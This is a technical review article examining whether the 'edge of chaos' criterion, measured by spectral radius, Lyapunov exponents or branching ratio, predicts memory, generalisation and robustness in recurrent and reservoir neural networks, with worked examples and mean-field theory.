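# Does the edge of chaos predict how well recurrent neural networks generalise and withstand disturbance?

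## What the criterion says and how its quantities are measured

A recurrent neural network computes its state at each time step from its previous state and the current input. Because the state carries over, the network can respond to the order and timing of its inputs, and engineers use such networks for sequences such as speech, text or sensor readings. A small disturbance to the state also carries over, and it may shrink or grow with each step. If all disturbances die out fast, the state soon holds no trace of earlier inputs. If they grow, the network is chaotic, and two almost identical histories end in quite different states. An old rule of thumb says that computation works best at the boundary between these regimes, the "edge of chaos".

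Whether that rule helps anyone choose, train or trust a network depends first on how they find the boundary. Researchers have used the spectral radius of the weight matrix, the largest Lyapunov exponent and the branching ratio. These three numbers define different conditions, which can give different results even in networks of one or two units.

### The network and the rule of thumb

The standard recurrent network has the form

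x(t+1) = tanh(W x(t) + V u(t) + b)

Here x(t) lists the activations of the network's N units at step t, u(t) is the input, W is the N-by-N matrix of recurrent weights, V holds the input weights and b is a constant bias. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Its slope is 1 at zero and falls towards 0 on either side, so a unit whose activation is near −1 or 1 barely responds to a small change in its total input.

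A readout, usually a weighted sum, converts the state into an answer. Ordinary training adjusts all the weights. In a reservoir computer, W and V are random and stay fixed, and training changes only the readout, so it becomes a linear regression. The echo state network is one kind of reservoir computer.

Because W is not trained, its overall strength has to be chosen in advance. Jalan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reservoir as a Dynamical System*, describe the usual method, which is to draw a random matrix and rescale it until its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, equals a chosen number. In a linear network, one without the tanh, every disturbance eventually decays if the spectral radius is below 1, and at least some grow without limit if it is above 1. Ceni and Gallicchio (2023), in *Edge of Stability Echo State Network*, explain why the rule of thumb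 is to choose a value of about 1, or slightly less. A strongly contracting network is stable but has a short memory, so practitioners set the network as close to instability as they can while keeping it stable.

### Where the idea came from

The phrase "edge of chaos" is older than reservoir computing and comes from the study of cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that each update their state from their neighbours' states using a fixed lookup table. Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, recount how Christopher Langton gave each table a number, λ, the fraction of its entries that lead to anything other than one chosen "quiescent" state. Langton sampled many automata at increasing λ and found that their average behaviour went from fixed patterns to periodic ones, then to long-lived complicated patterns, and finally to apparent randomness.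 He argued that computing requires a system to store and move information, that both require long-lasting activity with correlations over long distances, and that such activity is most likely near the critical λ where order gives way to chaos.

Norman Packard tested this by evolving automata to determine whether more than half of their cells started in state 1. He used a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines the best candidates of each generation. After 100 generations, the surviving rules clustered around two critical values of λ, roughly 0.25 and 0.80.

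Mitchell and colleagues ran a similar experiment 30 times and got a very different result. The lowest λ among the 3,000 rules in their final generations was about 0.33, and only five rules had it. They did not replicate Packard's experiment exactly, because they could not obtain his mutation rate and some other settings. But they also had an argument that does not depend on the settings. The task is symmetric between 0s and 1s, so a rule that does it well should have about as many 0s as 1s in its table. Its λ should therefore be near 1/2, in the middle of the supposedly chaotic range. A rule that other researchers designed by hand has a λ of exactly 1/2, and its behaviour is not chaotic. It scored about 0.98 on the experiment's measure of success, while no evolved rule scored above 0.95.

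A companion article by Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber, *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, makes the more general objection that no function of a system's equations, such as λ, can adequately describe how the system behaves once it runs. The objection also applies to the spectral radius, which is likewise calculated from the equations before the network receives any input. The article also reports one result in the idea's favour. Crutchfield and Young found that the sequences produced by the logistic map, a one-line equation that can generate chaos, become abruptly more complex, in the sense of formal language theory, at the onset of chaos. This result describes how rich a system's output is, but doesn't establish whether the system performs any given task well.

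The study of stability in reservoir computing starts from Jaeger's 2001 report, *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*. The advice to set reservoirs at the edge of chaos came slightly later. Yildiz, Jaeger and Kiebel (2012), in *Re-Visiting the Echo State Property*, trace it to studies of reservoirs of on-off units, in which performance peaked at a weight scale just below the critical one. They doubt that "edge of chaos" is the right name, because a reservoir that loses its stability typically starts to oscillate rather than becoming chaotic, and they prefer "edge of stability". Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) use that term differently in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*. There it refers to training by gradient descent, in which the sharpest curvature of the loss hovers around 2 divided by the learning rate, rather than to the state of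 a network as it runs.

### The echo state property

A network has the echo state property if, for a given input history, it ends in the same state whatever state it started from. Its current state then depends only on the input history, and is an "echo" of it. Training a readout depends on this property. In one demonstration, Jaeger fed a sine wave into a 100-unit network for 300 steps, discarded the first 100 and fitted the readout to the rest. This makes sense only if the arbitrary starting state no longer matters by step 100.

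Jaeger proved that a network of tanh units has the echo state property for every input if the largest singular value of W is below 1. This value is the greatest factor by which W can stretch any vector in one step. If two copies of the network start in different states and receive the same input, W shrinks the difference between them, and tanh cannot enlarge it because its slope never exceeds 1. The difference therefore shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step.

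The other result is that the property fails when the spectral radius of W is above 1, the input is zero and there is no bias. The all-zero state is then a resting state, so a copy of the network that starts there stays there. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so the network behaves like the linear network with matrix W, and almost any copy that starts close to zero moves away and never settles back.

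The singular-value condition is stricter than the spectral-radius condition because the largest singular value is never smaller than the spectral radius. In very large random reservoirs it is about twice as large, according to results that Basterrech (2017) summarises in *Empirical Analysis of the Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*. Scaling W to satisfy the singular-value condition therefore makes the weights in such reservoirs about half as large as the spectral-radius condition would allow. Jaeger reported from experience that the echo state property holds almost up to a spectral radius of 1. *Nonlinear system modeling with random matrices* (2012) later explained that in large random reservoirs with a spectral radius below 1, the update contracts differences between states with high probability.

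Scaling a random weight matrix to a spectral radius below 1 usually gives the network the echo state property. Training changes the weights in non-random ways, so the probability argument does not cover trained networks. Even for reservoirs, the mathematics does not support treating the condition as a guarantee, yet Yildiz and colleagues write that perhaps a majority of reservoir computing's users believe a spectral radius below 1 is all the property requires. *Chasing the Echo State Property* (2018) states that the condition is neither sufficient nor necessary when the input is nonzero.

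### One unit with weight 1.5

A spectral radius below 1 is not necessary for small disturbances to shrink, as a network of one unit shows. Let the recurrent weight be 1.5, with no bias and zero input, so that x(t+1) = tanh(1.5 x(t)). The spectral radius is then 1.5. The update leaves three states unchanged: 0, about +0.86 and about −0.86. At 0 the slope of the update is 1.5, so a small displacement grows by about half at each step. At ±0.86 the tanh curve is flatter and the slope is 1.5 × (1 − 0.86²), or about 0.39, so a small displacement shrinks by about 61 per cent per step.

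The unit therefore ends near +0.86 if it starts above zero and near −0.86 if it starts below, so the echo state property fails. The largest Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which a tiny difference between two states grows or shrinks. At both end states it is ln 0.39, about −0.93, so by this measure the unit is very stable and far from the edge of chaos. These results are consistent because the exponent describes only states that are already close together, while the echo state property requires all starting states to converge.

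Adding a constant input c gives x(t+1) = tanh(1.5 x(t) + c). A positive c lifts the curve, and the lower stable state moves up until it merges with the unstable one and both vanish. This happens when the curve just touches the line x(t+1) = x(t), where its slope is 1. Setting 1.5 × (1 − x²) = 1 gives x = −0.577, which corresponds to c = 0.2075. For any constant input above about 0.21, every starting value leads to a single stable state, so the network regains the echo state property even though the weight is still 1.5. At c = 0.3 that state is about 0.94.

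Jaeger's 2001 report has an example of this kind, a unit with weight 2 that keeps the property as long as its input stays between 3 and 4. Yildiz and colleagues give another, tanh(2x + 1), which converges to about 0.995 from every starting point. Manjunath and Jaeger (2013) explain the general mechanism in *Echo State Property Linked to an Input*. Strong input pushes tanh units onto the flat parts of their curves, where differences between states shrink, and a constant zero input puts the property most at risk. The original definition describes the allowed inputs only by their range. Most real signals pass through zero at some point, so their range includes zero, and the definition therefore also requires stability under an endless string of zeros, which no application will ever supply.

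Manjunath and Jaeger instead define the property for a particular input signal. A network has it if exactly one sequence of states, extending through all past and future time, is compatible with that signal. They then prove a zero-one law: if the input comes from an ergodic source, roughly one whose long-run statistics are the same in every sample, the property holds with probability either one or zero. A network can therefore be called stable for a kind of input, but a weight matrix can't be called stable on its own. Accordingly, they call it incorrect to scale a reservoir until the property just fails at zero input and treat that point as the border of chaos.

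The single unit with weight 1.5 is also a usable one-bit memory. A long enough pulse stronger than 0.21 switches it from one stable state to the other, and it then stays there. Losing the echo state property may therefore be useful in a network that has to store a decision, although it is a defect in one that has to follow its input.

### Two matrices with a spectral radius below 1

In a network of two units whose weight matrix has rows (0.9, 10) and (0, 0.9), both eigenvalues are 0.9, so the spectral radius is 0.9. With zero input and no bias, the long-run exponent is ln 0.9, about −0.105, so every small disturbance eventually shrinks by a tenth per step.

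In the short run, however, the network can amplify a disturbance. If the second component is displaced by a tiny amount d, the weight of 10 displaces the first component by 10d at the next step. The second component is still displaced by 0.9d at that point, and it continues to feed into the first. After n steps the first component is off by 10 × n × 0.9^(n−1) × d. This error peaks at 38.7d at steps 9 and 10, and doesn't fall below d until step 63. Until then, a readout from the first unit will be fragile, whatever the network's exponent.

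The largest singular value of this matrix is about 10.1, so it fails Jaeger's sufficient condition, but the network still has the echo state property for every input. Yildiz and colleagues list several families of matrices for which a spectral radius below 1 is enough, including triangular matrices such as this one. The proof relies on changing the units of measurement. If a displacement of the second component counts as a thousand times as large as the same displacement of the first, the weight of 10 becomes 0.01, the largest singular value in the new units is about 0.905, and the contraction argument applies. Matrices with no negative entries are another such family. The echo state property can therefore be guaranteed by drawing non-negative weights, scaling the spectral radius to below 1, and then flipping the signs of as many entries as desired. This procedure is more restrictive than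 scaling a random signed matrix to a spectral radius of 1.

A small change to the matrix removes the guarantee. Yildiz and colleagues study the matrix with rows (0, 10) and (−0.012, 1.1), which has a spectral radius of 0.977. At zero input the zero state is stable, but so are two other states, near (0.999, 0.438) and (−0.999, −0.438), so the echo state property fails.

The second unit excites itself with weight 1.1, which alone would drive its state away from zero. Feedback through the first unit counteracts this. Near zero, the feedback contributes about 10 × (−0.012), or −0.12, for a net weight of 0.98. But the first unit saturates, so once the second component has grown beyond a small size, the feedback stays at a magnitude of 0.012 while the self-excitation keeps growing, and the state moves away from zero. The eigenvalues describe only the neighbourhood of zero, where the feedback is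 still strong enough to prevent this.

| Network | Spectral radius | Largest singular value | Largest Lyapunov exponent | Echo state property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit, weight 1.5, zero input | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.93 at both stable states | fails |
| The same unit, constant input 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.68 | holds |
| Rows (0.9, 10) and (0, 0.9), zero input | 0.9 | 10.1 | −0.105 | holds |
| Rows (0, 10) and (−0.012, 1.1), zero input | 0.977 | 10.1 | −0.02 at zero, −0.12 at the other two stable states | fails |

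### Measuring Lyapunov exponents

The state of a network that receives real input never settles to a fixed point, so the exponent has to be calculated along the network's path. At each step, the Jacobian J(t) maps a tiny change in the previous state to the resulting change in the new one. It is W with each row i multiplied by that unit's slope, 1 − x_i(t)². After T steps, a tiny difference v between two copies of the network becomes J(T)⋯J(2)J(1)v. The largest Lyapunov exponent is the limit, as T grows, of 1/T times the logarithm of this vector's length, for a typical v. There are N such exponents, one for each direction in the state space, and the ordered list of them is the Lyapunov spectrum.

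Multiplying out the Jacobians directly does not work in practice. The numbers overflow or vanish, and all directions soon line up with the fastest-growing one, so that the others are lost. The standard cure is to straighten the directions out again after each step by means of the QR decomposition, which splits a matrix into a factor Q whose columns are perpendicular and of length 1 and an upper triangular factor R. Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020), in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, set out the procedure for networks driven by data:

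1. Pick an input sequence, set the state x to zero and set Q to the identity matrix.
2. Feed in the next input and update the state.
3. Compute the Jacobian J at this point of the path.
4. Replace Q with the product JQ, which shows how each direction has stretched and turned.
5. Decompose this product into a new Q and an R, and keep the new Q for the next step.
6. Add the logarithm of each diagonal entry of R (its absolute value, if the software returns negative ones) to a running total for that direction.
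7. After T steps, divide each total by T. Repeat for other input sequences and average.

The method works because the product of the first k diagonal entries of R is the factor by which a k-dimensional volume has grown, and these volumes give the individual rates one by one. Vogt and colleagues used 10 sequences of 100 steps and found that the calculation took about 4 per cent of the time needed to train the same network. Running the network for a while before measuring makes the estimates settle sooner, and decomposing only every few steps makes the calculation faster.

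The two-by-two matrix with the weight of 10 shows how much a finite run can affect the estimate. Starting from the identity, the procedure gives exactly −0.105 at every step, with no sign of the 39-fold transient. With the two starting directions in the opposite order, the estimate of the largest exponent is +0.37 after 10 steps and −0.035 after 100, though it eventually converges to the same limit. This example was chosen to be difficult, and the error may be smaller in large random networks, but an exponent within a few hundredths of zero from a 100-step run is weak evidence that a network is at the edge of chaos.

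The choice of input matters as much as the length of the run. Vogt and colleagues note that most earlier uses of exponents in machine learning had examined networks with the input switched off, which is rarely how anyone uses them. If the input comes from a stationary source, every sample of it yields the same stability in theory, so the exponent depends on the network and the input statistics. Wainrib (2014), in *A local Echo State Property through the largest Lyapunov exponent*, uses this result to build a test that takes little computation, replacing simulation with a formula for the exponent of a driven random network. The test establishes only local stability, so the unit with weight 1.5 would pass a test of this kind at either of its stable states.

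A simpler check, which needs no Jacobians, is to run two copies of the network on the same input from almost the same starting state and measure the distance between their final states. Jalan and colleagues recommend averaging the logarithm of that distance over many input sequences. They warn that the result is not a rate, because the measurement uses only the final step. They also warn that in a chaotic network the distance stops growing when it reaches the size of the region the state moves in, so a weakly chaotic network with a large region can score higher than a strongly chaotic one with a small region.

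Manjunath and Jaeger take a stricter view, arguing that no experiment of this kind can establish chaos or rule it out, because chaos is defined over infinite time and an input can expand differences for a while and contract them later. That may be more rigour than someone who runs a network for 200 steps needs, but the result is then more accurately described as growth in differences over 200 steps under that input.

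### The branching ratio

Networks of units that are either active or silent invite a different kind of bookkeeping, one that counts activity. The branching ratio m is the average number of units that one active unit activates at the next step. Suppose that A units are active now and that outside input activates h further units per step on average. The expected number at the next step is mA + h. If m is below 1, activity has a steady level, h/(1 − m), and any excess over that level shrinks by a factor m at each step. After k steps a fraction m^k is left. Since m^k equals exp(k ln m), the excess decays exponentially with a time constant of

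τ = −1/ln m

steps. At m = 0.9 this is about 9.5 steps and at m = 0.99 about 99.5. As m approaches 1 the time constant grows without limit, and above 1 activity multiplies until something else stops it. The appeal of m = 1 as a target for memory comes from this formula.

The value of m depends on the length of the time step, because counting active units at every other step turns m into m². Comparisons between networks with different time steps should therefore use τ. An estimate of m from recorded activity also has to separate the activity that units trigger in one another from the activity that the input triggers. In any steadily active network, the average number of active units stays the same from step to step, so the ratio of successive counts is close to 1 whatever m is.

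### Why the three boundaries differ

Spectral radius 1, exponent 0 and m = 1 are the same condition in an idealised linear network with no negative weights, where the weights leaving each unit add up to the same number s. If each weight is read as the expected number of activations it causes, the spectral radius and the branching ratio both equal s and the exponent is ln s, so all three boundaries fall at s = 1. The rule of thumb is probably most persuasive to someone with this case in mind.

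In real networks, the spectral radius alone doesn't determine the Lyapunov exponent, partly because tanh flattens as its input moves away from zero. For example, a single tanh unit with a recurrent weight of exactly 1 and a constant input of 0.5 settles at about 0.88, where the slope is 0.22. Its spectral radius is 1, supposedly the edge of chaos, but its Lyapunov exponent is about −1.5, the natural logarithm of that slope.

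When some weights are negative, the branching ratio and the spectral radius can fall on opposite sides of 1. Consider two units in which unit 2 excites unit 1 with weight 1.2 and unit 1 inhibits unit 2 with weight −1.2. The spectral radius is 1.2. If these are tanh units with zero input, the zero state is unstable and they keep oscillating. If they are instead on-off units that become active when their summed input reaches 1, an active unit 2 activates unit 1, but an active unit 1 activates nothing. The branching ratio m is therefore 0.5, and activity stops within two steps.

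The branching ratio can also fail to match the exponent, because it tracks the amount of activity and not its pattern. Suppose three on-off units each send their only connection to unit 1, so that any active unit activates unit 1 and nothing else. One active unit always leads to one active unit, so m is 1. But two copies of the network that start with different units active become identical after one step, because the network keeps no record of which unit was active. Differences can instead grow in a network where inhibition holds the number of active units steady but the smallest change reshuffles which ones they are.

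So a statement that a network "is at the edge of chaos" is incomplete unless it specifies which quantity was measured and, for the exponent, which input the network received. Two studies may both use the phrase but have measured different things.

### Which generalisation, and robustness to what

Generalisation is performance on data not used in training, and the evidence on recurrent networks concerns at least three versions of it. The least demanding is performance on new samples of the same kind as the training data. Learning theory usually studies this version through the generalisation gap, which is the expected loss on fresh data minus the loss on the training set. Tuci and colleagues bound a worst-case form of this gap. A small gap does not mean good performance, since a network can do equally badly on the training set and on fresh data.

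Stability is clearly relevant to performance on longer sequences. A network trained on 100 steps may have to run for 1,000, which gives errors in its state that were harmless early on time to build up. Harder instances of the problem, such as a larger maze than any in training, may also require the network to carry out more steps of a procedure, and it is much less clear how the growth rate of tiny disturbances relates to that. The exponent is defined without reference to a task, so any link with the three kinds of generalisation has to be established by experiment.

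A network is robust if its output changes little when its state, input or weights are disturbed. The exponent most directly measures the effect of disturbances to the state, and only very small ones over a very long time. The echo state property covers state disturbances of any size, also in the long run, but does not specify how long recovery takes.

When an error in the input persists, the network receives each new disturbance before it has recovered from the last. In a linear network whose weight matrix has rows (0.9, 10) and (0, 0.9), a constant offset in the input to the second unit shifts the first unit by a thousand times as much. With tanh units at rest, an offset of 0.0001 still shifts the first unit by almost 0.1, even though the network's exponent is clearly negative and it has the echo state property for every input.

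Changes to the weights alter the update rule itself. The change from the last matrix to the one with rows (0, 10) and (−0.012, 1.1) is small compared with the weight of 10, but it creates two new stable states. In all these cases, the effect on the output also depends on the readout, which can magnify a small change in the state or cancel a large one.

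## What the theory of large random networks predicts

In a network of thousands of units with random weights, a formula links the spectral radius to the Lyapunov exponent, because differences between individual units average out. The spectral radius does not determine the exponent in a network of only one or two units. For a large network without input, the formula puts the edge of chaos at a spectral radius of 1, which matches the rule of thumb. Input moves the edge to stronger weights, and memory is then best at weights weaker than those at the edge.

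### Replacing the network with one noisy unit

In the theory, each recurrent weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance g²/N, where g is the gain and N is the number of units. The eigenvalues of a large matrix of this kind spread evenly over a disc of radius g, so the gain is also the spectral radius.

Each unit adds up N small contributions, one from every unit. By the central limit theorem, this sum behaves like Gaussian noise with mean zero, and only its variance is unknown. The variance depends on how active the units are, and their activity depends in turn on the variance. Mean-field theory solves the two conditions together. For a network in discrete time, with random input of variance s² to every unit, they are

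Σ² = g²σ² + s²  and  σ² = ⟨f(a)²⟩

where a is a unit's summed input, Σ² is its variance, f is the activation function, σ² is the mean squared activation and the angle brackets denote an average over the Gaussian values of a. One can guess σ², calculate Σ² from it, use that to get a better σ², and repeat until the numbers settle. Haruna and Nakajima (2019), in *Optimal short-term memory before the edge of chaos*, simulated networks of 1,000 units, and the activity matched the solution closely. Their activation function has almost the same shape as tanh but makes the averages easy to calculate.

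The same reasoning gives the largest Lyapunov exponent. Suppose that two copies of the network differ by a tiny amount in every unit. At the next step each unit receives a random weighted sum of these differences, which multiplies their mean square by g². The unit then multiplies what it receives by its own slope, f′(a). The mean squared difference therefore changes by a factor g²⟨f′(a)²⟩ per step, and the exponent is half the logarithm of that factor:

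λ = ½ ln(g²⟨f′(a)²⟩)

### Why the boundary is at gain 1 without input

With no input and a gain g below 1, activity dies out. Tanh never increases the magnitude of its input, so σ² is multiplied by at most g² at each step. All units converge to zero, where the slope of tanh is 1, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln g, which is negative.

Without input, the exponent is positive at every gain above 1, even though the persistent activity pushes units onto the flatter parts of tanh and lowers the average slope. This follows from the Poincaré inequality, a standard result for Gaussian variables, by which the variance of f(a) is at most Σ²⟨f′(a)²⟩. The variance of f(a) is σ², and Σ² equals g²σ², so dividing both sides by σ² gives g²⟨f′(a)²⟩ ≥ 1. Equality holds only if f is a straight line, so for tanh the left side exceeds 1 and the exponent is positive.

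Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers discovered this transition in 1988 in networks that run in continuous time, where each unit's summed input h changes at the rate

dh_i/dt = −h_i + Σ_j J_ij tanh(h_j)

and J is the random weight matrix. The term −h_i pulls each unit back towards rest, and it shifts the disc of eigenvalues one unit to the left. The resting state loses its stability when the right-hand edge of the disc reaches zero, which happens at g = 1. Crisanti and Sompolinsky (2018), in *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks*, give the detailed derivation. Above gain 1 their equations also have solutions in which the network freezes into a fixed pattern or oscillates. They therefore followed two copies of the network with the same weights, and found that differences between the copies grow in the frozen state. Chaos is the only stable solution above gain 1 when the network is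 infinitely large, according to the account of the 1988 result by Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*.

Small networks may behave differently than large ones just above the boundary. At a gain of 1.05, about 9 per cent of the eigenvalues lie outside the circle of radius 1, which is about 93 eigenvalues in a network of 1,000 units but only about two in a network of 20. With so few directions in which activity can grow, a small network could plausibly oscillate, and Yildiz and colleagues observed that reservoirs typically start to oscillate when they lose stability.

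### Input moves the boundary

When the network receives input, Σ² is larger than g²σ², and the inequality only guarantees that g²⟨f′(a)²⟩ is at least 1 − s²/Σ². The exponent can therefore be negative at gains above 1. Input pushes units towards the flat parts of their curves, which is also how it stabilised the single unit with weight 1.5.

Even weak input has a large effect. Haruna and Nakajima's critical values correspond to gains of 1.18, 1.22 and 1.28 for input variances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. An input with a standard deviation of 0.1 is small for units that range from −1 to 1, yet it stabilises a network with gain 1.1 that would otherwise be chaotic. A reservoir scaled to a spectral radius of 1 is therefore well inside the stable region once it receives such input.

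How far the boundary moves depends on the strength and frequency of the input and on the fraction of units that receive it. *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2009) showed that the intensity of oscillating input needed to eliminate chaos is lowest at a nonzero frequency, although the network's own chaotic activity is strongest at frequency zero. According to *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network* (2023), no input, however strong, can suppress the chaos if it reaches less than a critical fraction of the units. This fraction depends only on how chaotic the network is without input.

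In networks where strong inhibition balances excitation, the inhibition cancels most of any signal that all units share. *Input correlations impede suppression of chaos and learning in balanced rate networks* (2022) found that such common input therefore has to vary much more strongly than input that differs between units to suppress chaos, and that the remaining chaos interferes with training methods that rely on this suppression. In networks with gates, which control how much of the old state a unit keeps, input can even cause chaos. So no general correction converts the critical gain without input into the critical gain with input.

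### Memory peaks before the edge

The usual measure of memory is memory capacity. For each delay n, one fits a linear readout to reproduce the random input from n steps ago, and records the fraction of that input's variance that the readout recovers. The sum of these fractions over all delays is the memory capacity. It can't exceed the number of units the readout uses.

Haruna and Nakajima separated this sum into the contribution of the latest input, which reaches each unit directly, and that of all older inputs, which can survive only by circulating through the network. The second part, the network memory, peaks at a gain above 1 but below the critical gain for the given input, where the network is stable with its input but would be chaotic without it. Two other measures, based on mutual information and Fisher information, peak in the same region.

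Their formulas also show how far the peak is from the edge. The table gives the values per readout unit for an input variance of 0.01.

| Gain | Largest Lyapunov exponent | Network memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.136 | 0.76 |
| 1.00 | −0.060 | 0.86 |
| 1.03 | −0.044 | 0.87 |
| 1.10 | −0.019 | 0.81 |
| 1.18 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 1.30 | +0.026 | 0.34 |

Network memory peaks near gain 1.03, where a small disturbance halves in about 16 steps. The peak is very flat, so gain 1.00 gives almost the same memory. At the edge of chaos, memory is more than a quarter below its maximum. The old advice to set the spectral radius to about 1 would therefore work well here, and better than measuring the exponent under the actual input and tuning it to zero.

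The peak comes from two opposing effects. A higher gain passes more of the signal from one step to the next, which helps the network retain old inputs. It also increases the activity that the network generates by itself, which adds variance to each unit but no recoverable information about the input. Total memory, which also counts memory of the latest input, is close to its maximum of 1 when the recurrent weights are weak and declines as the gain rises, so it has no such peak.

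Haruna and Nakajima point out that one can tune the input instead of the weights. At a gain of about 1.14, an input variance of 0.02 gives the network more memory than 0.01 or 0.04. Tuning the input is useful for reservoirs made from physical materials, whose internal connections are hard to adjust.

### Three separate points in continuous time

In the discrete-time model, the exponent turns positive as soon as the typical Jacobian has an eigenvalue outside the unit circle. Schuecker, Goedeke and Helias (2017), in *Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks*, found that these two events no longer coincide in continuous time. They added independent, rapidly fluctuating noise to every unit of the 1988 model. Part of this noise, common to all units, was the signal to remember.

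As the gain g rises, the network first becomes locally unstable, when g²⟨f′²⟩ reaches 1. From then on, at every moment, disturbances in some directions grow. Chaos starts only at a higher gain, when the variance of the input a unit receives from the rest of the network equals the variance of the unit's own state. In one example, this gain is 1.48. Between the two gains, disturbances still die out in the long run.

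Schuecker and colleagues attribute this to the timing of the input. A disturbance has to stay aligned with an expanding direction for a while to grow. Fluctuating input keeps changing which directions expand, so the disturbance loses alignment before it has grown much. They call this dynamic suppression of chaos, in contrast to the static suppression caused by the flattening of tanh. In *Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks*, Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba (2026) tested how the gap between the onset of local instability and the onset of chaos depends on the speed of the input. They simulated 4,000 units with a saturating activation function. When the noise stayed correlated for half of a unit's time constant, local instability began at a gain of about 2.5 and chaos at about 4. When it stayed correlated for 10 time constants, at the same integrated strength, local instability began at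 1.8 and chaos at 2.1. For input that never changes, their theory gives a single threshold. The gap also narrowed, to about 0.25, with an activation function that hardly saturates.

In Schuecker and colleagues' model, network memory peaks between the onset of local instability and the onset of chaos. The best gain depends on how old the input is. The network contributes more memory at the onset of local instability for delays shorter than about five time constants, and near the onset of chaos for longer delays. This qualifies the rule of thumb, because the value of being near the edge depends on how long a memory the task needs.

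Slow fluctuations, a popular sign of criticality, are unreliable evidence that a driven network is at the edge of chaos. In the same model without input, the time over which a unit's activity stays correlated with its own past grows without limit at the transition. With fluctuating input, this time stays finite, and for stronger input it is longest inside the chaotic regime.

### How much the memory peak depends on the readout

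Both memory calculations assume that the readout uses very few of the network's units, whereas an ordinary echo state network reads out all of them. Under this assumption, correlations between units are negligible and memory capacity is proportional to the number of readout units.

In *Neuronal correlations shape the scaling behavior of memory capacity*, Takasu and Aoyagi (2025) let the number of readout units grow with the square root of the network's size. Each pair of units is only weakly correlated, but the number of pairs grows fast enough that each additional readout unit adds less memory than the one before. A single unit provides the most memory near the edge of chaos, but the rate at which returns diminish changes smoothly with the gain, including there. Returns diminish faster with stronger input, weaker recurrent weights and less internal noise, all of which make the units more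 alike. The best gain for one readout unit may therefore differ from the best gain for several hundred.

The readout makes up for some of its lost memory with a greater capacity for nonlinear processing. Takasu and Aoyagi also measured this capacity, by testing how well the readout could reproduce products of past inputs. In a network with the echo state property, the total capacity for linear and nonlinear functions of the past equals the number of readout units. Changing such a network's gain therefore shifts capacity between memory and nonlinear processing without increasing the total. The gain that gives the best memory is not necessarily the best for a task that mostly needs nonlinear processing.

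A more basic reason to doubt the measure is that a memory capacity reported for one gain and one input scale is a poor guide to what the same network will remember when the data are scaled differently. *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2025) showed that, in nonlinear random networks, memory capacity can take any value between its upper and lower bounds depending only on the scale of the input. In a linear network without noise, it is almost always at its maximum, whatever the weights.

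### The argument from gradients

When all the weights are trained, the edge of chaos matters for a second reason. Training by gradient descent needs to know how the error at one step depends on the network's state at earlier steps. Over T steps, this dependence is the product of Jacobians J(T)⋯J(2)J(1), which is the same product that defines the Lyapunov exponents. The gradient that links two moments T steps apart therefore scales roughly as exp(λT). For T = 100 the factors are as follows:

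- With λ = −0.1, the gradient shrinks to exp(−10), or about 0.000045 of its original size.
- With λ = 0, it keeps roughly its original size.
- With λ = +0.1, it grows by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000.

In the first case, recent inputs contribute so much more than an input from 100 steps ago that gradient descent can hardly learn to use the older one. In the last case, a tiny change to the weights can alter the result drastically, and training becomes unstable. Longer dependencies require an exponent closer to zero. To keep the factor between 0.1 and 10, the exponent must be within 0.023 of zero for 100 steps and within 0.0023 for 1,000.

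*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) makes the argument for a linear network, in which gradients can keep growing only if the spectral radius is above 1. A tanh network that receives input can have vanishing gradients even with a spectral radius above 1, for the same reason that it can be stable, so the Lyapunov exponent is the better guide. *Gradient Flossing* (2023) extends the argument to the whole Lyapunov spectrum and uses it to design a training method. Each exponent in the spectrum describes how fast the gradient grows or shrinks along one direction. A network can learn a long dependency with only some of its exponents near zero. A few directions that preserve the signal may be enough, while the others contract and remove disturbances.

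The argument can be used to predict whether gradient descent can learn a long dependency at all, but not the test error, because two networks that both learn the training data may perform very differently on new data. It is also irrelevant to tasks without long dependencies. At λ = −0.1, for example, the gradient keeps 61 per cent of its size over five steps, which is ample for learning. An exponent measured before training describes only the starting point, since training changes the weights that determine it.

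### Finite networks and heavy-tailed weights

Mean-field theory is exact only for infinitely large networks, and finite ones can deviate from it systematically. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) calculates this deviation for feedforward networks, where a signal passes through successive layers rather than time steps. Each layer multiplies a disturbance by a random factor. If that factor is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average disturbance over many networks stays constant, but in most networks the disturbance shrinks by about 1 per cent every two layers. A typical finite network therefore needs stronger weights to reach the edge of chaos than mean-field theory predicts.

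With 64 tanh units per layer, the critical weight variance (the counterpart of g²) was 0.14 higher than the theory for infinite width predicts. After 96 layers, the median squared gradient had fallen to 0.08 of its initial value at the edge predicted for infinite width, but only to 0.83 at the corrected edge. Caesar also trained such networks to classify images. Starting them at the corrected edge improved accuracy slightly in shallow networks and greatly in deep ones, where most standard initialisation rules failed. We would expect this if the edge matters mainly because it makes training possible. The numbers do not apply directly to recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step.

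The distribution of the weights can affect the theory's predictions more than network size does. Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz (2025), in *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied heavy-tailed weight distributions, in which a few values are extremely large, as measurements suggest for connections in the brain. A parameter α sets how heavy the tails are, with α = 2 for Gaussian weights and smaller values for heavier tails. For α below 2, mean-field theory predicts that an infinite tanh network without input is unstable at every gain, so it has no edge of chaos.

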